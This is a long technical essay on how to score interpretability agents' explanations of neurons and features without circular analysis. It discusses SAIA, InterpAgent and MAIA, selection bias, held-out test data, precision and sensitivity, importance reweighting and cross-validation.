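SAIA works in rounds of two stages. In the first, it experiments much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion. In the second, a self-evaluation, a separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images are supposed to show the object, but only the first ten have the suspected attribute. An image generator makes the images and the target model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise, SAIA receives the images, prompts and scores, and begins another round.

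The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows a run on a model that detects suits. SAIA first concluded that the model relied on corporate settings, but some corporate images scored low and others scored high. In the next round, it compared men and women in suits and concluded that the model relied on a man wearing the suit. SAIA accepted this conclusion after the example images it expected to score high got between 0.65 and 0.75 and those it expected to score low got between 0.17 and 0.27.

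This is a good way to discover things, and the failed self-evaluation led SAIA to the better answer. It also means that the self-evaluation images shaped the explanation. They are used to compute the in-loop scores and determine when the run stops, and after a failed round they become evidence for the next hypothesis. SAIA has at most ten rounds, though most runs end after two to four. If no explanation passes, it returns the one whose predictions best matched the model's behaviour, typically the most recent.

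The developers' choices can also shape an explanation. They set the pass threshold empirically, meaning after they had seen some results. They also instruct the agent to consider contextual and demographic biases, and give it two sample answers: a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards in a beach setting. Some of the models they tested SAIA on had planted preferences for white objects, for beach settings, or for people of a particular age or gender. SAIA therefore began with useful hints about the kind of answer to expect, which would help less on a model with an unfamiliar fault.

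### Did the winning explanations get new images?

The main reported measure is a "predictiveness score". The researchers again use the explanation to generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. They then sort the model's actual responses into high and low, and calculate the share of the 20 images that were predicted correctly. They describe this measure as similar to the self-evaluation score. The main difference is that it counts individual images instead of comparing two averages.

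The score is free of selection effects only if the researchers generated new images after SAIA settled on its explanation. There are signs that they did. Their description of the score starts with generating the images, and their list of tools in the appendix marks the image generator DALL·E 3 as "used for the evaluation", while the self-evaluation used Flux. But in the appendix they also present the self-evaluation scores, averaged over ten rounds, as evidence that the explanations improve. They don't state in the main text or the appendix that they rescored the winning explanations on new images.

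According to the project page for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, SAIA checks its findings on "unseen test cases". Every image is unseen when the generator makes it, but no longer is once SAIA has read the result for that image or the result has determined which explanation is returned.

If the researchers did reuse the images, the effect would differ between the methods they compared. One baseline wrote a description from the highest-scoring images alone. Another, a MAIA-style agent, ran experiments but did not evaluate itself. Each produced one explanation and received one score, while SAIA usually had two to four attempts to select from. Part of SAIA's lead over these baselines could therefore come from selecting an explanation that scored well by chance.

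The third baseline is more informative. The researchers ran ten independent MAIA-style agents and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score, as in the constructed best-of-ten example. If they reported the same score they used to pick the winner, this baseline probably gained more from luck than SAIA did. SAIA still beat it by a clear margin, so if the researchers treated both methods alike, selection is unlikely to explain all of SAIA's advantage.

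The developers also cite the steady rise in predictiveness from round to round. Some of that rise could occur even if the explanations didn't improve, provided that runs that have passed keep their passing scores in later averages. With useless explanations and a pass mark of 15 out of 20, the average would rise from 50 percent in the first round to about 55 percent in the tenth.

### Evidence that SAIA's gains are real

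Better evidence comes from comparing SAIA's answers with the truth. The researchers built 130 image models, each with a known dependency of one of 18 kinds. Each model combines a program that detects an object with another that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. As the poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* sets out, the score follows three rules:

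- If the object is missing, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If the object and the attribute are both present, the score is the object detector's own score.
- If the object is present without the attribute, the score is (1 − α) times the detector's score.

α sets the strength of the dependency. At α = 0.9, a bird away from the beach keeps a tenth of its score, and at α = 0.5 it keeps half. Some of the planted dependencies contradict common associations, such as a suit detector that scores suits higher when women wear them. SAIA did less well on these demographic cases, and its developers suspect that prior associations in the agent's language model influenced its results.

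To see how high the predictiveness score could go, the researchers also wrote the correct description of each model and scored it the same way. SAIA's average came close to this upper bound at both strengths. This is encouraging, but any inflation in SAIA's score would also narrow the gap, since the correct description gets only one attempt and SAIA may get several.

Using a judge to compare descriptions avoids this difficulty. GPT-4 received the correct description, SAIA's description and one from a baseline, and picked which of the last two was closer in meaning to the correct one. The researchers repeated each comparison ten times. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the three baselines at rates of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.62, with uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.03, where 0.5 would mean no difference. SAIA's advantage was smaller at α = 0.5.

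SAIA never saw the correct descriptions during a run, so it could not have selected its explanations to do well on this measure. Its advantage is therefore real, though modest. If GPT-4 chose at random whenever two descriptions were equally close, a rate of 0.6 means the share of cases where SAIA did better was 20 percentage points larger than the share where it did worse. GPT-4 only judged which description was closer, so the rate doesn't measure how often either was right.

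A smaller experiment does show how often SAIA was right. The researchers made ten more models that each depended on two attributes. Five needed both together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA named both attributes for four of these, and the MAIA-style agent for none. The other five responded to either attribute. SAIA named both for only one and neither for three, while the MAIA-style agent again never named both. The developers think runs may end too early, once SAIA has found one attribute. Testing on new images would not necessarily reveal that an attribute was missing, because an explanation that mentions only wooden benches can pass a test made of wooden benches and plain ones.

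SAIA also examined two widely used models: CLIP, which matches images with text, and YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars. Neither model had a planted dependency, so there was no correct description to compare with SAIA's explanations. After SAIA had finished its explanations, the researchers selected real photographs with and without the attribute each one named and measured the models' average scores.

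| Model and object | Generated images: with / without attribute | Difference | Real photographs: with / without attribute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
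| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

All five differences kept their direction, so the explanations hold to some extent outside the generator that SAIA used to find them. The CLIP differences shrank by a third or more, and the one for wine glasses almost disappeared, while both YOLOv8 differences grew. These changes do not measure inflation as defined above, because photographs and generated images are different populations.

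The image generator needs to be checked separately because new images will share its biases. SAIA's developers noticed that it almost always drew a man when they asked for "a person wearing a tie". To test the effect, they used a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man and varied the share of men in the generated images of "a person" from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the correct dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men.

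### How Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system chooses features

InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published in 2026, has one more stage to audit, because it can choose which features to explain.

A user gives the system prompts sorted into groups, such as languages. Its FeatureFinder component measures every feature on every prompt and looks for features that are more active in one group than in the others. It keeps a feature if the difference is large enough and is significant at p < 0.001 after correction for the number of features. A language model then discards most of these candidates. Only 30 of the 753 features proposed for Germanic languages remained, and 6 of the 3,394 proposed for Semitic languages.

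Marin-Llobet and Ferrando validated the surviving features by comparing their activations on prompts from the matching category with those on random control prompts. The difference was significant in every category (p < 0.0001). They used 500 prompts per language, which is also the search's default, and do not state that these were new prompts. If the prompts were the same, the validation could hardly have failed, because FeatureFinder had kept these features for being more active on those prompts.

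Like a whole-brain search, the corrected search can be good evidence that a feature distinguishes one language from others. With 500 prompts per language, the search probably doesn't inflate the size of the difference much. Repeating the comparison on the same prompts would add no further evidence.

The instructions for FeatureExplainer, the part of InterpAgent that writes the explanations, contain another filter. Before forming a hypothesis, a language model judges whether the feature is related to the topics under study. If the model judges it unrelated, the run stops, and an optional setting also deletes the feature from the list of results. FeatureExplainer always saves a record of the rejection, so an auditor can count these cases. Without that count, a success rate would describe only the features that passed the filter.

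### How it scores the explanations

FeatureExplainer can take its first hypotheses from the examples that activate a feature most. For one of its seven metrics, a language model judges how well each hypothesis fits the top activating examples, so the same examples can both suggest an explanation and help score it. Some samples are also small. Detection, for instance, uses five activating and five non-activating examples.

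The system stops early when the same explanation stays in first place, its average rank has almost stopped improving, and new control prompts reveal no more counterexamples. The metrics behind the reported win rates therefore guide the run and help determine when it ends.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's breakdown by round adds to the doubts about those win rates. Five equally good explanations would each come first 20 percent of the time.

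| Language model and layer | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
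| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The figures for Claude and Gemini are close enough to 20 percent that a random ranking could easily have produced them. If each revision improved on the last, the fourth should have won clearly more often than the first, but for Gemini it won less often. GPT-4o mini's original explanations won much more often than 20 percent, so for that model the ranking seems to reflect a difference in favour of the original over any single revision.

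In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say their method produces "sharper and more falsifiable explanations" than one-shot labels. The claim that they are more falsifiable is well supported, because the system records every hypothesis with its tests and results, and anyone with the record can check them. The win rates do not support "sharper", however. Testing the finished explanations on new prompts could have settled cheaply whether they are sharper, since a complete run with GPT-4o mini costs about $0.006 per feature.

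Marin-Llobet and Ferrando have one piece of evidence from outside the loop. Other researchers had spent about a day analysing a small model of Python code by hand and had identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks correctly. FeatureFinder, run on the same model with 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax, recovered two of the four in under two minutes. One was the top neuron for strings in double quotes, and the other was among the top neurons for strings in single quotes. FeatureFinder missed the third because that neuron responds to both kinds of quote and so does not distinguish between the groups, and it missed the fourth because that neuron works on a quantity the tool did not measure.

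The people who found these neurons had not used FeatureFinder's prompts or scores, so the match is not circular. But the test was small, and its 16 categories included both kinds of quotation mark. The test also supports the system's choice of neurons more than its explanations of them. FeatureExplainer then explained 14 of the neurons FeatureFinder had found, with an average accuracy of 75 percent, but this was measured on prompts written inside FeatureExplainer's own loop.

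## Choosing test inputs that can show an explanation to be wrong

Testing an explanation on new inputs avoids the inflated scores that come from reusing the data it was based on, but if the agent writes those inputs from the explanation, they still miss whatever it leaves out.

### Twenty out of twenty

The hypothetical unit responds to trains or dogs, but an agent has labelled it "trains". This time a separate program receives the finished label and generates ten new images of trains and ten of unrelated things, such as fruit and furniture. The label predicts high activations for the trains and low ones for the rest, and all 20 predictions are correct.

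A researcher then draws 1,000 photographs at random from a large collection. Suppose 20 of them activate the unit, 10 showing trains and 10 showing dogs. The label predicts activation for the 10 trains and nothing else. Two measures describe how well it does:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of activating inputs that the explanation correctly predicts. Here it is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Many papers call it recall.
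- **Precision** is the share of predicted activations that really occur. Here it is 10 out of 10, or 100 percent.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

Sensitivity, precision and F1 are all perfect on the 20 generated images. The program generated no dogs, so the explanation's low sensitivity doesn't show up in them. It appears only in a sample that includes whatever activates the unit, whether or not anyone thought of it.

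Adding random photographs to the test helps, but only slowly. If 1 percent of photographs show dogs, ten random ones will include a dog about 10 percent of the time, and a researcher needs about 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Looking at photographs that activate the unit is much quicker. Half of those show dogs, so five chosen at random will include a dog 97 percent of the time.

### Positive testing

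Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people since Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Its 29 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them, which was any three numbers in increasing order. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted the rule, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it.

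Someone who guesses "numbers increasing by two" might try 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. That answer doesn't help, because 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the real rule. The essay *Positive Bias* suggests trying 20-23-26 instead. If the guess were right, these numbers wouldn't fit, so learning that they do shows it is wrong.

In Wason's experiment, only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wason divided the number of tests that contradicted a participant's current guess by the number that fitted it. This ratio averaged 1.79 for participants whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

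Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a *positive test strategy*, a tendency to try cases that should have the property in question. This strategy can expose a guess that is too broad. If the rule were "even numbers increasing by two", someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" could try 1-3-5 and learn that it breaks the rule.

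For an explanation of a unit, the chance that a positive test fails is 1 − precision. The chance of finding an error with a random input for which the explanation predicts no activation is

a(1 − s) / (1 − as/p)

where a is the share of all inputs that activate the unit, s is sensitivity and p is precision. Most units activate rarely, so this chance is usually small. If a unit activates on 2 percent of inputs, and its explanation has 50 percent sensitivity and 50 percent precision, a positive test exposes an error half the time and a random negative test about 1 percent of the time. Positive tests are therefore a sensible way to start. But "trains" has a precision of 100 percent, so no number of positive tests will show that it is incomplete.

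In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran positive tests. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages also activated the feature. They call this share "feature sensitivity", but it is closer to precision as defined above, because it measures how often inputs that should activate the feature do so. They did not use a written explanation, so a bad explanation could not have caused a low score.

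Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability measure, 82 activated on at most five of their ten new passages, and 23 on at most two. Chance may explain some of the 82, because ten passages is a small sample. A feature that activates on 80 percent of such passages would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 3 percent of the time, but on two or fewer almost never.

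The new passages were also good imitations. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature, and 83 percent of those that did, to be "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples. A few features with clear descriptions are therefore much narrower than those descriptions suggest, and someone who reads only activating passages would not notice. This test cannot reveal a feature's second, unrelated meaning if it is missing from the 15 passages.

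### Whether language models do the same

Jhaveri and colleagues ran a version of Wason's task on eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning before each answer, for a total of eleven set-ups. Each game began with three numbers that fitted several plausible rules, and the model had up to 45 turns to guess the rule and test new numbers. A program checked whether each test fitted the model's current guess.

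In all eleven set-ups, the models made more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. The three models that ran both with and without written reasoning found more rules with it, even though they made fewer contradicting tests relative to fitting ones.

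The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick one property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property.
- **Dual-Goal** asks the model to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The answers are two neutral names, "DAX" and "MED", instead of yes and no.

For the six set-ups with reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42 percent to 56 percent across the two instructions. For the five without reasoning, it rose from 19 percent to 25 percent with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13 percent with Dual-Goal.

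These results probably apply only partly to interpreter agents. Most of the hidden rules were broad, which makes contradicting tests especially useful, and the models tested are older than those now available. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73 percent of games without special instructions and had one of the highest ratios, so newer models may need less help.

Still, the instructions take little effort to try. An agent that has just tested a steam train could reverse the property "machine" and test an animal, which might lead it to dogs. Haklay and colleagues saw their agent make similar changes without such an instruction. While studying an attention head on sentences in which one person gives something to another, the agent wrote a new prompt about a company sending a proposal to a client.

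### Pooling prompts from rival labels

MAIA's developers scored its descriptions with inputs that came partly from other descriptions of the same unit. They compared MAIA with MILAN, an older system that writes a description from exemplars alone, and with human experts, who described a quarter of the units using MAIA's tools. The scoring had four steps:

1. For each of a unit's three descriptions, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. For "intricate masks", these included a Venetian mask and a red bus.
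2. All 42 prompts went into one pool. Another instance of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least.
3. An image generator made the images, and the target model returned the unit's activations.
4. The developers averaged the activations for each group. A good description should have a high average for its best matches and a low one for its worst.

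MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three image models in the study, and often about as well as the experts'.

Pooling can help with the trains-or-dogs unit if a rival description mentions dogs. Suppose the three labels are "trains", "dogs" and "trains and dogs", and the pool has 11 prompts with trains, 10 with dogs and 21 neutral ones. The seven best matches for "trains" all show trains, so the label still gets a perfect average on its best matches. If GPT-4 picks the seven worst matches at random from the 31 prompts without trains, about two will show dogs, and the unit's response to them will raise an average that should be low. The worst matches for "trains and dogs" are all neutral, so that label should score better.

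If all three descriptions leave out dogs, however, the pool will probably contain none. This could easily happen because MILAN works from the unit's exemplars, MAIA often starts with them, and the experts had access to them too. If those exemplars mostly show trains, all three may miss the dogs. MAIA's developers acknowledge that this evaluation mainly distinguishes between labelling methods and depends on those methods to produce relevant prompts. A high score therefore shows that a description did well against its rivals, but not how much of the unit's behaviour it covers.

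### Near misses, edits and counterexamples

Negative inputs are more useful when they resemble the positive ones. A bus is a better test of the label "trains" than a bowl of fruit, since a response to the bus would suggest that the unit detects vehicles in general. A railway station with no trains would show whether it responds to tracks or platforms.

Editing an image, as MAIA did with the bow tie, makes the comparison cleaner. If an edit replaces the train with a bus and leaves the station unchanged, any change in activation probably comes from the vehicle.

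Near misses and edits test inputs similar to those an explanation describes. They can show that "trains" should have been "vehicles" or "railways". But if the unit also responds to dogs, an agent could test hundreds of buses, trams and stations without discovering it, because dogs are too unlike trains to be near misses.

An adversarial search can look further away. A second agent with access to the unit can search for inputs that the explanation gets wrong. Researchers can also run the target model on a large collection of images or texts and keep those that activate the unit when the explanation predicts they won't. On the trains-or-dogs unit, this search would quickly find dogs, even if neither the agent nor the researcher had thought of them.

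One reliable counterexample refutes the claim that a unit responds only to trains. The number of counterexamples does not show how often the explanation fails on ordinary inputs, because the search targeted failures. If the agent revises its explanation after seeing the counterexamples, the new version needs to be tested on other inputs.

### Strong, weak and absent activations

OpenAI originally scored each neuron's explanation on the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives an example of an error that this mixture would probably miss. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The top passages contain "2000", so the explanation correctly predicts that they activate the neuron. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any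 of the five random ones does is about 0.5 percent. The wrong explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron.

To find such errors, the researchers built two sets of sentences for each of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For the set that measured precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. For the set that measured sensitivity, a program searched a large body of text, without using the explanation, for words that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each word fitted the explanation.

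The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, sensitivity of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these explanations, those with higher original scores did no better (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, but this narrow range doesn't affect the absolute error rates.

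The strongest activations alone are a poor sample even for measuring sensitivity. If the trains-or-dogs unit responds a little more strongly to trains, its top 15 images could all show trains even though half of the images that activate it show dogs. A researcher can avoid this by dividing the range of activations into bands and sampling inputs from each, including some that don't activate the unit at all. The bands depend on the unit's response and not on the explanation, so the sample can include dogs even if nobody expects them.

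### A fixed natural sample

A researcher can also draw a set of ordinary inputs before seeing any explanation, then use it to test every explanation of every unit. Different kinds of input appear in this set in roughly the proportions that the target model would receive, and an agent cannot make the test easier by choosing a convenient explanation.

Human researchers studying how Pythia-160M, a small language model, completes one kind of sentence, in which it has to work out who receives something, published a label for its head 2.6. They called it a "previous-token" head, meaning that it mostly takes information from the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this label on ordinary text, and their agent's experiments did not consistently show the pattern.

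They therefore tested the head on 150 samples from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them, and the true figure is probably between 34 and 50 percent. The label describes a real tendency and may work better on the sentences that the original researchers used, but as a general description of the head it is wrong more often than right. The agent's own experiments raised this doubt, so tests that an agent designs can count against an explanation.

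Even natural samples can mislead if they all come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one collection would have suggested a clear explanation that another collection contradicted.

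The same thing happened with other neurons. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They found patterns about as often for random directions in the model's internal space. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to the datasets, each of which covered a narrow part of the language and occupied a separate region of that space. They recommend testing explanations on several datasets.

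A natural sample also has to be large if the unit rarely activates. If a feature activates on one passage in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 passages will usually contain no activations, so it can't be used to measure sensitivity.

### Which score to compute

A good sample can still give a misleading result if the score gives little weight to the errors it reveals. In the trains-or-dogs example, the label "trains" is wrong about only the 10 dogs among the 1,000 photographs, so its accuracy is 99 percent. Nearly all the photographs it gets right show neither trains nor dogs.

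*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. It started with correct labels for which inputs contained a unit's concept, then damaged the labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removed about half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of real units on which the score fell.

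| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

The missing-labels test resembles the trains-or-dogs case. For an ideal unit, removing half of the correct labels lowers sensitivity to 50 percent but leaves precision at 100 percent, so precision alone cannot detect the missing labels. Mean activation difference, which compares a unit's average response to inputs with and without the concept, often fails this test too. MAIA's scoring uses a close variant of this metric.

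Five scores passed both tests, including F1 and correlation over all inputs. Correlation failed when half the inputs were top-activating and half were random, as in OpenAI's design, because too few of the inputs could show that an explanation was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. No score can make up for a missing kind of input, and even F1 is perfect when the only inputs are ten trains and ten bowls of fruit.

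They also found that scores based on generated images tend to favour labels that are too narrow. These scores treat images generated from the label as positives and ordinary images as negatives, although some of the ordinary images may also contain the concept. Most of the scores that tolerate these unmarked positives fail the missing-labels test.

One suggested remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and sensitivity on existing ones, as in the GPT-2 XL study. This is practical, but the resulting F1 is not the F1 on ordinary text. A list of 20 phrases weights rare and common phrases equally, so the measured precision can be higher or lower than it would be on ordinary text.

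### Reweighting a deliberately chosen sample

A researcher who deliberately includes many activating inputs can still estimate how an explanation would do on ordinary ones. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing input x from the natural population, q(x) the probability of drawing it for the test, and h(x) any quantity to be averaged, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

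E_p[h(x)] = E_q[(p(x) / q(x)) × h(x)]

where E_p is the average over the natural population and E_q the average over the test's way of sampling. In other words, each input in the test counts p(x)/q(x) times. An input that the researcher made ten times more likely than normal counts one tenth as much.

This can change the result greatly. Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, of which 1,000 activate a unit. A researcher tests an explanation on 50 activating images and 50 others. The explanation correctly predicts activation for 45 of the activating images and wrongly predicts it for one of the others, so its precision on the test sample is 45 out of 46, or 98 percent.

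In the collection, activating images are 1 percent of the total, but they make up half the test. Each one therefore has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The corrected precision is

(45 × 0.02) / (45 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. Sensitivity stays at 90 percent, because all the activating images have the same weight.

The corrected figure is also very uncertain because it depends on a single image. It would be 100 percent if the explanation had made no wrong predictions of activation, and 19 percent if it had made two. To estimate precision well, the researcher should also include more images for which the explanation predicts activation, and adjust their weights to match.

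In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used reweighting to make human evaluation affordable. Calculating a correlation over all inputs would require people to judge whether every image in a dataset fits the explanation, at a cost of about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. The researchers instead chose images likely to matter most to the correlation, using the neuron's activation and a guess by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, about whether each image fitted the explanation. After reweighting, they needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform random sampling to reach a similar error.

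The sampling formula also included a small constant that gave every image some chance of selection. Without it, reweighting can fail completely. If an agent never samples dogs, the sampling probability q(x) is zero for every image of a dog, and reweighting the images it did sample cannot make up for the missing ones.

The weights are also unusable if nobody knows p(x) or q(x). A researcher who samples from a fixed dataset can calculate both. But when an agent writes prompts for an image generator, the researcher has no practical way to calculate how likely the agent was to write a particular prompt and get a particular image, or how often that exact image would occur among natural photographs.

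Very unequal weights cause a different problem, because a few inputs then determine the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each input. If 99 inputs have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 4, so the test is roughly as informative as four equally weighted inputs. The researcher then needs more inputs of the kind that received the large weight.

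## Keeping the final test data away from the agent

Even a representative set of inputs stops being a fair test once the agent has learned from it. Before a run begins, researchers have to decide which inputs the agent may explore and which to reserve for the final score. They then have to keep all information about the reserved inputs from the agent until its explanation is final.

### A policy from neuroscience

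Kriegeskorte and colleagues followed their demonstrations of circular analysis with a policy for avoiding it. A researcher asks four questions in order, until one of them settles how to proceed:

1. Can the study do without selection? A neuroscientist can test every voxel, correct for the number of tests and report all the results. Likewise, a researcher can have an agent explain every unit in a layer, or a random sample of units, and report every score.
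2. If not, is the selection independent of the result? A researcher who can demonstrate this may use all the data both to select and to measure. Picking every hundredth neuron in a layer qualifies, because the choice does not depend on any activations.
3. If not, can the researcher split the data? The agent then explores one set of inputs, and the researcher scores the finished explanation on another.
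4. If not, can the researcher model the bias? This means simulating the whole analysis many times without a real effect and measuring how large an effect appears anyway. If that is impractical too, the last resort is to mark the affected results as circular. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest red marks on the bars of a graph. For an agent, the equivalent is to label every in-loop score as one wherever it appears.

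An agent that revises its explanation after seeing activations nearly always needs final test data that it hasn't seen. Choosing units at random removes one source of bias, but the agent still uses data to choose among explanations.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard the exploration data as used up in arriving at a specific hypothesis. Collecting more data is expensive in neuroscience because it takes more hours in a scanner, but researchers can usually run an interpreter agent's target model on more text or images for very little money. A shortage of data therefore justifies testing on the exploration data only when a unit rarely activates.

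The policy also puts the burden of proof on the researcher. Selection can distort results in ways that are hard to predict, so failing to think of a problem does not show that there isn't one.

### A different measure on the same inputs

Instead of splitting the data, a researcher might choose an explanation by one measure and report another. Neuroscientists do something similar with orthogonal contrasts. A contrast gives each condition a weight, and two contrasts are orthogonal if the products of their weights add up to zero. Choosing voxels by A+B and then testing A−B meets this condition, but the test is still biased if there are more measurements of A than of B. Equal numbers of measurements remove that bias, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that the test can still be biased if the noise is correlated over time, as it is in fMRI.

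Two scores for an explanation can be related in the same way when they come from the same inputs. Suppose an agent picks the best of k equally good explanations by one score and reports another. If the errors in the two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, then

inflation of the reported score = ρ × s × m_k

where s is the standard error of the reported score and m_k is the average of the highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten explanations m_k is about 1.54. In the example of the ten useless explanations, the winning score was 17 percentage points too high. Reporting a different score with the same standard error and a correlation of 0.8 would still leave it about 14 points too high.

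Correlations of that size are plausible for SAIA's self-evaluation and predictiveness scores, since a lucky set of images would raise both.

Even a correlation of zero does not always make a test valid. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against selecting voxels by how well a statistical model fits them overall, because this favours large effects in either direction. The positive and negative errors may cancel on average, but extreme values become too common, so an ordinary significance test gives too many false positives.

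### Repeating the selection in every fold

Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently than a single split, which uses each input only for training or only for testing. The researcher divides the data into several parts, called folds, then trains a classifier on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the scores.

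The researcher also has to repeat the selection for each split, using only the training folds. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, simulated what happens otherwise. They created two groups of 80 samples, each sample with 20,000 random features, so no classifier could really do better than 50 percent. When they used all the data to select the features whose averages differed between the groups by more than 0.10, the classifier's test accuracy was 91 percent. When they selected features from the training data alone, it was between 45 and 56 percent.

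The threshold was lenient enough that about half of the 20,000 features would pass by chance, because the difference between the averages of two groups of 80 such random numbers has a standard error of about 0.16.

Other steps can leak information too. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues point out that a researcher who rescales the data must calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training set alone. If the classifier has settings to tune, they recommend nested cross-validation, which uses an inner round of splits within the training data to choose the settings and the outer test fold only to measure the result.

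To cross-validate an interpreter agent, a researcher would have to start a new agent for each fold, with no memory of the others, and let it form and revise its own explanation. If the agent also chooses which unit to study, each new agent would have to make that choice again. Five folds might then produce five explanations, some about trains and some about vehicles. Their average score would measure how well the procedure works, but not how good any one explanation is. A single reserved test set is simpler when the aim is to judge one explanation.

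### When a model writes the inputs

Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat two data sets as independent if their noise is independent. Two scans of the same person can meet this condition, because a real effect should appear in both while the noise differs. Odd and even images from one scan do not meet it, because the noise lasts longer than the gap between images and each image shares some noise with its neighbours in the other set. Researchers should therefore keep data points that depend on each other in the same set.

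The accidental features of a generated input, such as the wording, the background or the other objects in the picture, correspond to noise. Two sets of generated inputs are independent if they are drawn separately from the same population, so that the accidental features of one set don't influence those of the other. Two sets with no sentence or image in common may still not be independent.

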